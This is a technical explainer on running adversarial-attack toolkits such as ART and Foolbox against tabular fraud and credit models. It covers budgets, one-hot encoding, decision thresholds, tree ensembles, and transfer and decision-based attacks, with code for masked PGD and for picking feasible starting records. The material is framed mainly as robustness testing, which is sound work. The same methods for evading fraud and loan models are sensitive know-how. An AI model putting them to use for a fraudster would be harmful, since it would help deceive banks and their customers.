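# Using image-based adversarial-robustness toolkits on tabular data

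## Adversarial attacks, robustness toolkits and tabular records

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output that it did not give for the original. Most research on adversarial examples, and most software for producing them, has dealt with images. But banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, where a row describes a payment, an applicant or a patient. General-purpose libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans and Foolbox contain attacks that can also run on these rows. Whether the results are meaningful depends on assumptions the attacks carry over from images.

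### An image and a loan application

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the scale that the image classifier GoogLeNet used, and the classifier then labelled the panda a gibbon with very high confidence. That step matches the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, so a person can't see the difference between the two pictures.

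Their explanation rests mostly on the arithmetic of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts all n inputs by ε, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 the total rises by about 10.5. For a record of 61 numbers with the same ε and m, it rises by about 0.004. Real models of small tables tend to have larger weights, so the real difference is smaller, but an attacker on a table still can't rely on thousands of invisible changes adding up.

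Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, describe a banking counterpart to image attacks. After a model advises rejecting a customer's loan application, the customer enters false information to get a different answer. Most people can tell whether an altered picture still shows a panda, but judging whether an altered loan application still looks credible takes someone who knows lending. Columns, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable, since that expert will probably check the income closely and the number of pets hardly at all.

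Deciding whether a model's changed answer is wrong also takes more care with tabular data. A panda under invisible noise is still a panda, but an applicant whose salary really has doubled may deserve the loan, in which case a model that changes its answer has made no mistake. Even for images, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that an input can meet an attack's criterion while the model's new decision makes perfect sense to a human. In fraud and credit, the clearest cases are those where the record changes but the facts do not, so the payment is still fraudulent or the applicant's finances are the same as before.

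### Scores, thresholds and the size of a change

A fraud or credit model usually returns a score, the probability it assigns to the class of interest. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the paper that documents ART, defines a classifier's predicted class as the one with the highest probability. With two classes, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the score. Deployed systems often use a different decision threshold, τ, which the operator sets to suit the business, and act when the score exceeds it. On fraud data, τ is typically far below 0.5, because genuine payments vastly outnumber frauds and the model learns to give nearly everything a low score.

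In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony trained a model on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and set the decision threshold τ at 0.192. The system rejected one application because its risk score was 0.275. Changing a single column, the status of the applicant's checking account, lowered the score to 0.127, and the system accepted the loan. With a threshold of 0.5, both versions would have been accepted, so an attack that relies on the class predicted at that threshold uses the wrong test for success.

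The change itself is the perturbation. If x is the original record as a list of numbers and p the list of changes, the altered record is x + p. A norm turns p into one size:

- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |pᵢ|.

For changes of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 in three columns, the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size an attack may use. Some attacks fix ε and look for any perturbation within that limit that succeeds. Others look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built their library, *Foolbox*, around this idea.

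How an attack searches depends on what the attacker can see of the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, mainly the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. A black-box attack uses only the model's replies to queries. If the replies contain probabilities, the attack is score-based, and it can estimate a gradient by changing inputs slightly and comparing the replies. If the replies contain only "accept" or "reject", the attack is decision-based. Brendel and his co-authors argued for decision-based attacks, saying that real applications rarely reveal their scores. They also list transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the real system. A fraudster targeting a bank will usually have only decisions or a substitute model to work with, while a bank testing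 its own model can use any of these methods.

### What a tabular record contains

Every number in an image is a brightness between 0 and 255, and an attacker who controls the image can change each one independently. Tabular records are less uniform: of the 20 columns in the German Credit dataset, 7 hold whole numbers, such as age, and 13 hold categories, such as the purpose of the loan.

Many models accept only numbers, so categories need a numeric encoding. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with one column for each possible category, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. The checking-account column in German Credit has four possible codes, so it becomes four columns, and the second code becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Cartella and colleagues had 61 columns in place of 20 after encoding all 13 categorical columns this way. An attack that treats these as 61 independent numbers can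 produce values such as (0.2, 0.7, 0, 0.4) for the checking-account columns, which don't match any answer an applicant could have given.

Numeric columns raise a different problem, that of units. A change of 1 is large for a number of dependants and trivial for a loan amount, so practitioners often rescale columns before training, in one of two common ways:

- Min-max scaling computes (x − min) / (max − min), which puts the column's observed values between 0 and 1.
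- Z-score scaling, or standardisation, computes (x − μ) / σ, where μ is the column's mean and σ its standard deviation.

Suppose that ages run from 20 to 70, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 10. An age of 45 becomes 0.5 under min-max scaling and 1.0 under z-score scaling. A perturbation of 0.1 means five years under min-max scaling and one year under z-score scaling. The same budget ε can therefore permit quite different changes to a person's record, depending on a preprocessing choice that the attack may not take into account.

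An attacker can't change some columns, such as the total a customer has borrowed in the past or the discount on an online purchase, because the system fills them in itself. Columns also constrain one another. If a table stores a customer's smallest, average and largest payment, the average has to lie between the other two, so raising one column alone can break the rule even if every value looks plausible by itself. A feasible record satisfies all the type, range and relationship rules of its table. An image is feasible under little more than the requirement that each pixel value stay within its range (and be rounded to save the file).

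### Tree ensembles and their stepped output

The models also differ, since image classifiers are neural networks and the usual choice for tables has long been a tree ensemble. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on single columns ("is the loan amount above 5,000?") that ends in a number, and an ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately on resampled data and averages their outputs. Boosting, the method behind XGBoost and CatBoost, adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

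*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 data sets and found the trees ahead at every tuning budget on medium-sized data (about 10,000 training rows). Part of the reason seems to be that tables contain abrupt, irregular patterns. Smoothing the target values in the training data markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but hardly changed the networks', as one would expect if the networks had never learned the irregular patterns.

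That lead has since shrunk. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared untuned boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. On the 1,815 data sets that TabPFN could handle, boosted trees came first on 31.6%, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Pretrained models like TabPFN, called tabular foundation models, now lead tuned tree ensembles on the public leaderboard TabArena, according to *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026), a report from a developer of such models. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models and found that tabular foundation models did well up to 100,000 training rows but lost to tuned traditional methods on larger tables and on grouped data. Trees also train much faster than ordinary neural networks, and Jiang and colleagues found them strongest where columns are heavily skewed, as amounts of money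 often are. People who test fraud or credit models are therefore still likely to encounter tree ensembles.

A tree's output depends only on which side of each cut a value falls. If the trees cut the loan amount at 5,000 and nowhere nearby, raising it from 4,200 to 4,999 doesn't change the score, but raising it to 5,001 can make the score jump. Adding many such trees together produces more and smaller jumps, but the score is still flat between them. The gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so it can't show a gradient-based attack which way to change the input.

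### What a toolkit does, and where the three libraries came from

With a toolkit, users don't have to write attacks from scratch. In ART, the user wraps the trained model in a classifier object, which gives every attack the same interface for getting predictions, whether the model comes from PyTorch or XGBoost. The user then sets up an attack on that object and calls the attack's generate() method on an array of inputs. The method returns an array of the same shape with altered values, but doesn't indicate which rows are feasible records.

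CleverHans came first, in 2016, from researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and elsewhere. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain why it was needed: without a shared reference implementation, nobody can tell whether a model that scores well under attack is robust or the attack was badly implemented. The library is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language (Goodfellow, 2018, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*). Foolbox followed in 2017 from the University of Tübingen. Rauber and colleagues presented it as an improvement on CleverHans, with support for more machine-learning frameworks and a wider choice of success criteria, including user-defined ones.

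ART is IBM's library, and its paper, first posted in 2018, was revised as the software grew. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM Research's release note for version 1.4, version 1.0 extended the library's support beyond deep learning to conventional models, and beyond images to other data, including tables. The new wrappers covered XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn. IBM donated the project to the Linux Foundation in 2020. However, a library can accept a tabular model and its data without attacking them sensibly, and even the paper for version 1.0 treats inputs mostly as images.

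### The generic attack loop

Underneath their differences, most of the iterative attacks in these libraries share a skeleton. Cartella and colleagues set it out for a fraudulent transaction; in slightly plainer notation, with x as the original record and x̃ as the current candidate, it runs:

```
x̃ ← starting point
while the model still flags x̃, or x̃ is too unlike x:
    x̃ ← perturb(x̃, x)
return x̃
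```

The attack picks a starting point, perturbs it, and checks whether the model gives the answer the attacker wants and whether the candidate is close enough to the original. It repeats this until both conditions hold. Real implementations also limit the number of rounds.

Some attacks start with the rejected application and move away from it until the model accepts the result. Others start with a record that the model already accepts, however little it resembles the original, and move it towards the original, checking at each step that the model still accepts it. Because these attacks rely on that check throughout the search, an error in it affects the whole path.

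Nothing in the loop asks whether x̃ could exist as a row of the table. That check is one of six parts which need separate attention when the input is a record:

| Part of the attack | What it settles for a loan application |
|---|---|
| Input assumptions | Which numbers the attack receives, and what types and ranges it takes them to have |
| Search procedure | How the attack chooses the next change, with or without a gradient |
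| Stopping rule | Which score counts as acceptance |
| Loss function | Which quantity the search lowers or raises on its way to acceptance |
| Validity checks | Whether the altered application is a feasible record that the applicant could have submitted |
| Similarity measure | How far the altered application has moved from the original, and in which columns |

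## What the toolkits assume about input data

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation lists tables among the supported data types, along with images, audio and video. So ART can take a batch of loan applications as an array with one row per applicant and 61 numbers in each row.

A toolkit may accept a table as an array without being suited to tabular data. One of ART's tutorial notebooks, available on nbviewer, runs the decision-based attack HopSkipJump on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after flattening each 28-by-28 picture into a row of 784 numbers. According to a comment in the notebook, tabular data "would be suitable too". But all 784 columns hold brightness values on the same scale, so the demonstration includes none of the features that make data such as loan applications difficult to handle. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024)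 lists three of these features: categorical columns, columns that can't change, and relationships between columns. *TabAttackBench* (2025) adds differences in scale and missing values.

The parameters and defaults below come from *art.attacks.evasion*, the online reference for the attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The reference lags behind the software. It omits two attacks listed in NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*, and the documentation still covers the MXNet framework, which the developers dropped according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Neither release added an attack or a setting for tables. The latest version in June 2026 was 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to the download tracker Pepy. Defaults in an installed version may differ from those given here, and Python's help() function shows them.

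### Continuous numbers

ART attacks take records as one numeric array, and none of the general-purpose attacks has a parameter for marking columns as whole numbers, yes/no values or categories. The defaults make sense only if every value between two legal values is also legal. SaliencyMapMethod changes a column by 0.1 at a time (`theta = 0.1`), which turns 2 dependants into 2.1. DecisionTreeAttack moves a value 0.001 past a cut in a decision tree (`offset = 0.001`). If the tree separates one dependant from two at 1.5, the attack can write 1.501 dependants, even though 2 would have the same effect.

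ZooAttack estimates gradients by changing a column by variable_h = 0.0001 and querying the model to see how the score changes. If the column is age, min-max scaled from a range of 20 to 70 years, that change is less than two days. A tree ensemble will nearly always return the same score before and after it.

The only rounding parameter in the reference, round_samples, belongs to an attack on video. But ART has one attack built for discrete inputs, MalwareGDTensorFlow, which alters Windows program files. Each byte in these files has a limited set of possible values, so the attack searches among continuous vectors and then replaces each result with the nearest vector that stands for a real byte. It also changes only regions of the file where changes do no harm, leaving alone, for example, the two fixed letters at the start. The attack needs a neural network that reads raw bytes, so a bank can't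 use it, but a list of legal values and a list of places where changes are allowed would also work for a table.

Many tables mark missing values as NaN ("not a number"), and a neural network without special handling for NaN can return NaN for the whole gradient. Since version 1.6.0, according to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes, FastGradientMethod and ProjectedGradientDescent (PGD) replace such gradient values with 0.0 and log a warning. The developers wanted to keep long runs from failing near the end. But if a record has an empty cell, the attack may then have no direction to move in and return the record unchanged, and a tester who misses the warning will count the record as robust.

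### A shared range and a shared budget

Users set the permitted data range in ART with clip_values, a minimum and maximum on the classifier object. Attacks such as PGD clip any value outside this range to the nearest limit. After min-max scaling, a range of 0 to 1 suits every column, at least for values within the ranges already in the table. After z-score scaling, no single range suits every column. The ages in the earlier example (mean 35, standard deviation 10) run from −1.5 to 3.5, while heavily skewed loan amounts might reach 6. A shared maximum of 6 would therefore permit an applicant aged 95.

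ART has stored the two limits as arrays since version 1.3.0, according to Safety CLI's copy of those release notes, so it is worth testing whether a given attack works with a separate minimum and maximum for each column. HighConfidenceLowUncertainty, however, takes a single min_val and max_val for all features, which default to 0 and 1. GeoDA divides its input by the upper clip value or, if the user hasn't set one, by the largest value in the input. In an unscaled loan application, the largest value may well be the loan amount. If that amount is 5,000, GeoDA's default search tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to 500 in the original units, which is far more than any possible change in age.

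MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks* also documents a single pair of limits for the input data, (0.0, 1.0) by default, even though its example input is a flat row of numbers. By contrast, according to *Tabular Classification*, the manual for Bosch's commercial testing service AIShield, users upload a file with the minimum and maximum of every column.

The perturbation budget is a bigger problem than the range. In FastGradientMethod, PGD, AutoAttack and SquareAttack, eps defaults to 0.3 and the norm to L-infinity, so each column can change by up to 0.3. For the ages above, this means 15 years under min-max scaling and 3 years under z-score scaling. Switching an applicant's checking account from the first code to the second takes (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), a change of 1 in two columns. An attack with a budget of 0.3 can't complete this switch, and any change it does make to those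 columns produces an illegal value. Rounding to the largest entry only restores the original category, because the original code keeps at least 0.7 and no other code can exceed 0.3.

Raising eps to 1 makes the switch possible but also lets every min-max-scaled number move across its whole range. Setting a separate budget for each column avoids this. FastGradientMethod, BasicIterativeMethod and PGD allow it by accepting arrays for eps and for the step size, eps_step. According to Safety CLI, the developers added this in version 1.5.0 for inputs such as images whose colour channels differ in kind, but it works just as well for tables. Column budgets fit the L-infinity norm, which already limits each column separately. An L2 budget is one total for the whole record, so a list of column budgets has no obvious meaning there. AutoAttack and AutoProjectedGradientDescent are still documented as taking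 a single number.

### Independent columns

The reference documents no way to declare that two columns depend on each other. Suppose a table stores a customer's smallest, average and largest payment. The per-column settings let a user freeze all three columns or release all three, but not require the attack to keep the average between the other two. A one-hot category with four columns has the same problem, since a budget of 1 for each column permits both the valid (0, 1, 0, 0) and the invalid (1, 1, 0, 0).

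PointwiseAttack in version 2 of Foolbox assumes that each input dimension can be changed independently. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the attack starts from an input that already succeeds and searches between that input and the original, one dimension at a time. Suppose checking-account status is one-hot encoded, and the original record has the first code while the starting record has the second. The search can return the first column to 1 before changing the second, and if the model still accepts the result, the applicant now has both codes.

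*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, notes that real systems reject records that violate rules about how features relate to each other, so a deployed system may catch such a record before it reaches the model. Simonetto's doctoral thesis observes more generally that methods from vision and text often produce feature vectors that correspond to no feasible object. An attack success rate that includes such vectors overstates what a fraudster could do.

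### Neighbouring columns

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and several of ART's black-box attacks use this to reduce the number of queries they need. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the attack of that name, notes that early black-box attacks approximated the gradient by sampling noise around an input, which took many queries when the input was as large as an image. Later attacks searched fewer directions, for example by using low-dimensional noise.

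Changing the numbers in a colour picture one at a time can take 150,000 queries or more, compared with 61 for an encoded German Credit record. The shortcuts therefore avoid very few queries on a table. They also assume that the order of the values is meaningful, but column order in a table is arbitrary, and "purpose of loan" may be next to "age" only because someone entered the columns in that order.

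In ART's parameters the assumption looks like this:

- ZooAttack has use_resize = True by default. It first attacks a version of the input resized to 32 by 32, then moves to 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 if needed.
- GeoDA searches in a two-dimensional frequency space, whose size the user sets with sub_dim = 10. The underlying method, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and a broad wave changes many neighbouring pixels together.
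- SimBA also uses the DCT by default (attack = 'dct', freq_dim = 4). Its alternative, 'px', works on single pixels.
- Wasserstein measures a change by the cost of moving brightness from one pixel to another, and kernel_size = 5 sets the neighbourhood for computing that cost. On a loan application, the equivalent would be moving some of the income into the number of dependants.

SquareAttack belongs here too, because it changes square regions at random positions. ART's reference describes its input only as "an array with the original inputs", so it is unclear whether the attack accepts a flat record. A tester should try it on two or three records before planning any work around it. The version in Torchattacks, a separate PyTorch library, explicitly requires images with channels, height and width, and values between 0 and 1. Reshaping a record into a small image might meet that requirement,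 but it would also create meaningless adjacency between columns.

A tester can check whether an attack depends on column order by shuffling the columns, adding a function that restores the original order before the data reaches the model, and rerunning the attack with several random seeds. If the average results change, the attack is relying on column order, which has no meaning in a table.

### The highest score as the decision

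HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack use ART's rule that the predicted class is the one with the highest score. This is the wrong test for the German Credit system, which uses a decision threshold τ of 0.192. Most of the attacks have no parameter for τ. The confidence parameter in ZooAttack and the Carlini and Wagner attacks only increases the margin required in favour of the new class under the highest-score rule, and does not set τ.

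Two ART attacks let the user change what counts as success. SquareAttack accepts user-defined functions for its success criterion (adv_criterion) and its loss. LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues designed for tabular data, has a threshold parameter that sets the lowest probability of the target class that counts as success. The default is 0.5. If a bank rejects applicants with risk scores above 0.192, a tester has to set the threshold to 0.808, because the probability of being a good risk is one minus the risk score. With the default, LowProFool would report success at a risk score of 0.4, even though the bank would still reject the applicant.

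In version 2 of Foolbox, attacks take a criterion and a distance as arguments, which default to misclassification and mean squared distance (Foolbox, *Gradient-based attacks*). If an ART attack has no such argument, users can use BlackBoxClassifier, which needs only a Python function that returns predictions, and write τ into that function.

### Which settings already help

The most useful existing tool is the mask, an array of ones and zeros that marks which columns an attack may change. ART documents masks for FastGradientMethod, PGD, AutoProjectedGradientDescent and HopSkipJump, among others, but not for BoundaryAttack, SquareAttack, ZooAttack, GeoDA or SimBA. Under an L2 budget, it matters whether the attack masks the gradient before or after scaling it. If the gradient is (3, 4), the budget is 1 and the second column is frozen, scaling first gives (0.6, 0), which leaves two-fifths of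 the budget unused. Masking first gives (1, 0). According to Safety CLI, PGD and FastGradientMethod have masked first since version 1.5.0, so older results with masks may understate the attack's strength.

This example uses PGD with a mask and a separate budget for each of seven min-max-scaled columns: age, loan amount, the four checking-account codes, and the customer's total past borrowing, which the system fills in.

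```
eps    = np.array([0.10, 0.05, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.10])
mask   = np.array([1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0])
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(classifier, norm=np.inf,
                                  eps=eps, eps_step=eps / 10)
x_adv  = attack.generate(x, mask=mask)
```

The age can now change by five years, the category can switch completely, and past borrowing stays fixed. But the attack can still return invalid values, such as (0.2, 0.7, 0, 0.4) for the checking-account columns or 41.37 for the age.

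HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack also accept `x_adv_init`, a user-supplied starting point. A tester can pass in a real application that the bank accepted, so the search at least begins from a feasible record. LowProFool adds `importance`, a weight for each column that increases the penalty for changing closely watched columns.

| Attack in ART | Image assumption | Available setting | What still needs new code |
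|---|---|---|---|
| FastGradientMethod, PGD | Continuous values, one budget of 0.3 | Array for eps; mask | Column types and relationship rules |
| AutoAttack | Continuous values, one budget of 0.3 | mask; choice of inner attacks | Budgets per column; column types and rules |
| HopSkipJump | One distance for all columns | mask; x_adv_init | Column weights, types and rules |
| BoundaryAttack | One distance for all columns | x_adv_init | A mask; column weights, types and rules |
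| ZooAttack | Resizable pictures, 128 updates at once | use_resize = False; lower nb_parallel | A mask; column types and rules |
| GeoDA | Two-dimensional wave patterns | sub_dim, which only changes their number | Search directions suited to a flat record; a mask |
| SimBA | Two-dimensional wave patterns | attack = 'px' | A mask; column types and rules |
| SquareAttack | Square regions of related values | adv_criterion; loss | Changes that ignore position; a mask |
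| Wasserstein | Brightness moves between nearby pixels | Own cost_matrix | A sensible cost of moving value between columns |
| LowProFool | Continuous values | threshold; importance | A mask; column types and rules |

Fewer of these settings work with tree ensembles, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, than with neural networks. Array budgets and importance weights belong to attacks that need gradients, which tree ensembles don't provide. SquareAttack's custom criterion is also unavailable for them, because SquareAttack and SimBA have required a neural network since version 1.5.2, according to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes. Of the black-box attacks in the table that still accept a tree ensemble, only HopSkipJump has a documented mask.

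### Attacks that run without testing anything

Some mismatches between an attack and a table produce an error, so a tester loses only a few minutes to them. By default, ZooAttack updates 128 coordinates at once (`nb_parallel = 128`), but an encoded German Credit record has only 61. Version 1.6.1 added an error message for `nb_parallel` values that are too large and a check of SimBA's frequency settings against the image size.

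Failures that raise no error are worse than those that do. Every attack's generate() method accepts extra named arguments, including ones the attack doesn't use. A tester can therefore pass a mask to BoundaryAttack, see no error, and get back records in which the columns that were meant to stay fixed have changed. AutoAttack carries a related risk. It has a documented mask argument and, since version 1.5.2, passes its extra arguments to the attacks it runs, but its standard set includes DeepFool and SquareAttack, neither of which has a documented mask argument. Supplying a list of inner attacks that support masks is safer.

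An attack can also do nothing. According to Foolbox's version 2 documentation, GradientSignAttack "does not do anything" if the model has no gradient, as with a tree ensemble. When ART's LowProFool fails on a record, it returns the original in the same array as its successes, so a tester who counts every returned row as an adversarial example will overstate the success rate. Nor does a long list of unchanged records prove that a model is robust, since the attack may never have started.

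Comparing x_adv with x column by column reveals both ignored masks and records that the attack left unchanged. PGD can also be checked with eps = 0, which it has accepted since version 1.6.0. The developers added this setting to help users verify an attack's setup. Every record should then come back unchanged, so any "success" must come from the labels or the preprocessing.

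## Which attack algorithms run on tabular models, and how they fail

An attack with the right settings can still fail on tabular data because of how it searches. Some attacks search using the model's gradients, some use its scores, and others use only its decisions. A neural network can provide all three, but a tree ensemble provides only scores and decisions. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) reference, the type of an attack's first argument usually shows what the attack needs. For example, CarliniL2Method accepts only classifiers that provide gradients, while HopSkipJump accepts any classifier. SquareAttack is an exception, because the reference lists it as accepting any classifier but its code rejects tree ensembles.

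### Gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of a loss function that rises as the model's answer gets worse, then moves every column by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps:

```
x₀   = x
xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )
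```

Here α is the step size and ∇L(xₖ) is the gradient at the current record. The sign function replaces each column's gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero. The projection Π returns any column that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.

A record might have three min-max-scaled columns: age 0.50, loan amount 0.30 and dependants 0.20. If the gradient is (0.9, −0.4, 0.001), its signs are (1, −1, 1), and a step of 0.03 gives (0.53, 0.27, 0.23). The number of dependants moves as far as the age, although the loss is 900 times less sensitive to it. If the column runs from 0 to 5, the applicant now has 1.15 dependants. Changing every input at once helps when attacking an image, but on a loan application it alters nearly every answer, including many that hardly affect the score. The L2 version of PGD moves columns in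 proportion to their gradients, so the most influential columns change the most.

The same budget permits a larger change under min-max scaling than under z-score scaling, and the ratio between the two varies by column. If loan amounts run from 0 to 20,000 with a standard deviation of 2,500, a budget of 0.3 permits a change of 6,000 under min-max scaling and 750 under z-score scaling, a ratio of 8. For the ages in the earlier example, the ratio is 5. So no single factor converts a min-max budget to a z-score budget, and two studies that both report ε = 0.3 may have tested quite different attacks.

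Yes/no columns are affected most by z-score scaling. If a share p of records has the value 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. Switching from 0 to 1 therefore takes a change of at least 2 in scaled units, and about 10 for a category that only 1% of applicants have. With ε = 0.3, the attack can't make that switch and can only produce invalid values between 0 and 1.

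PGD can also fail because its steps are too small. In Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, PGD turned out weaker than FGSM, the simpler attack it is supposed to improve on. The two researchers had trained a small neural network on z-scored security data, including records of network traffic from a public data set called UNSW-NB15. Their measure, the Robustness Index, is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3. A lower value means a stronger attack. They then varied PGD's step size, always with ten steps:

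| Attack on UNSW-NB15 | Farthest a column can move | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The whole budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

Ten PGD steps of 0.01 can move a column by at most 0.10, so PGD could not use the full budget at six of the ten budgets that Rajhans and Khawarev tested. They treat ten such steps as enough to cover a budget of 0.30 and blame PGD's weaker results on projection, which they think cancels progress on z-scored data. But projection does not explain the gap at small budgets, because it leaves a column at the limit, where FGSM would have put it. The table fits the simpler explanation that the steps were too small, since PGD overtakes FGSM at α = 0.05, the smallest tested step with which ten steps can cover the largest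 budget. Steps that are too small would weaken PGD on images in the same way.

Their remedy, setting the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps, works as a minimum. It lets a column reach its limit if every step goes in the same direction, and a somewhat larger α leaves room for a change of direction. If columns have separate budgets, the minimum applies to each column separately. For example, a one-hot column with a budget of 1 and ten steps needs an α of at least 0.1.

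The Carlini-Wagner attacks minimise the size of the change plus a constant c times a loss that stays high until the attack succeeds, with no fixed limit on the size. If c is too small, the record hardly moves, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the L2 version tries several values of c by binary search. ART also includes an L0 version, CarliniL0Method, which tries to change as few columns as possible. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the columns that contributed little, and repeats. Changing a few columns suits a loan application better than changing every column slightly. The attack also accepts a mask, but it still writes fractional values into the columns it changes.

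Gradient attacks on neural networks can be very effective when they account for column types and rules. CAPGD, a version of PGD by Simonetto and colleagues, cut one network's accuracy on web addresses from 93.6% to 10.9%.

### Surrogate models for tree ensembles

A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, so PGD can attack it only by transfer. The tester trains a surrogate (a differentiable substitute, usually a neural network) to reproduce the ensemble's scores or decisions, then runs PGD on the surrogate. An altered record counts as a successful attack only if it changes the ensemble's decision at the real threshold τ.

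That final check matters because networks tend to smooth over the abrupt jumps that trees learn. If an attack lowers the loan amount, and the network's score crosses τ at 5,200 but the ensemble's crosses at 5,000, stopping at 5,150 succeeds only against the network. Going further past the network's threshold makes the attack more likely to transfer, but it requires a larger change.

Cartella and colleagues tried a transfer attack on a fraud-detection system in production. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than before but automatically accepted only 6 of the 44 (13.6%). Because most of the changes lowered the score too little, the researchers propose aiming for a lower score in future. They kept the details of the system secret, so the result may not carry over to other systems. A low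 transfer rate also doesn't prove that an ensemble is robust, because the surrogate may be a poor copy of it.

A bank testing its own ensemble can also read the split thresholds directly from the trees and use them to choose which values to change. ART's DecisionTreeAttack works this way, moving values just past the thresholds that lead to a leaf with a different prediction. However, it accepts only a single scikit-learn decision tree, so users have to write the equivalent for XGBoost themselves.

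### Decision-based attacks: Boundary and HopSkipJump

Decision-based attacks start from a record the model already accepts and move it closer to the rejected original. They don't need the slope of the model's score, so they have much less trouble when that score changes in steps.

BoundaryAttack does this by a random walk. Each round, it proposes a small sideways move, which keeps the distance to the original about the same, and then a small move towards the original. It keeps a proposal only if the model still accepts the record. The attack shortens its steps when many proposals fail and lengthens them when most succeed. The ART defaults allow 5,000 rounds with many queries in each. That is fine for a bank testing its own model, but a fraudster would find it hard to hide so many queries.

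HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it estimates a direction. It repeats three operations:

1. **Binary search.** The attack tests the midpoint between the accepted record and the original. If the model accepts the midpoint, it replaces the accepted record, and otherwise it becomes the new rejected end. Ten such tests shrink the gap about a thousandfold.
2. **Direction estimation.** Now that the record lies just on the accepted side of the boundary, the attack makes B small random changes u₁ … u_B and notes a reply φ of +1 for each acceptance and −1 for each rejection. The average (1/B)·Σ φᵦuᵦ points roughly towards the accepted side.
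3. **Step and return.** The attack moves the record in that direction, further into accepted territory, and searches back towards the original. If the direction was good, the new boundary point is closer to the original than the old one.

Suppose a model rejects loans above 5,000, the original record is for 8,000 and the starting record is for 3,000. The midpoints are 5,500 (rejected), 4,250 (accepted), 4,875 (accepted) and so on towards 5,000. Near 5,000, random changes that raise the amount mostly lead to rejection and those that lower it mostly lead to acceptance, so the average points to lower amounts. Changes in unrelated columns roughly cancel out. Small random changes produce different replies here because binary search has placed the record right beside a cut, while the trees' output is flat almost everywhere else.

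Categories are harder to search. The midpoint between the checking-account codes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which no applicant has. The search still uses the model's output at that point, and the boundary it finds may disappear when the record is rounded to a real code. Small random changes to a value of 0 are also useless if the trees split at 0.5, because they never reach that threshold.

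The attack also needs a starting point that the model labels differently from the original record. If the user doesn't supply one, ART tries up to 100 random ones by default (`init_size = 100`). Random noise works well for images because any combination of pixel values is a legal image, and a classifier with a thousand labels will almost certainly give noise a different label from the original. A credit model has only two answers, so it may reject every random record and leave the attack without a starting point. If the model does accept one, that record might have three checking-account codes and an average payment above the largest payment. Nothing in the training data resembled such a record, so its score is largely arbitrary, and the search will keep some of the impossible values.

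A real application that the bank accepted is a better start, preferably one close to the original. It also has to remain accepted once the frozen columns have taken the original applicant's values. In this sketch, `risk` returns the model's scores and `frozen` lists the columns that can't change:

```
accepted = X_train[risk(X_train) <= tau]
starts = []
for row in x:
    pool = accepted.copy()
    pool[:, frozen] = row[frozen]
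    pool = pool[risk(pool) <= tau]
    gaps = np.abs(pool - row).sum(axis=1)
    starts.append(pool[gaps.argmin()])
x_adv = attack.generate(x, x_adv_init=np.array(starts))
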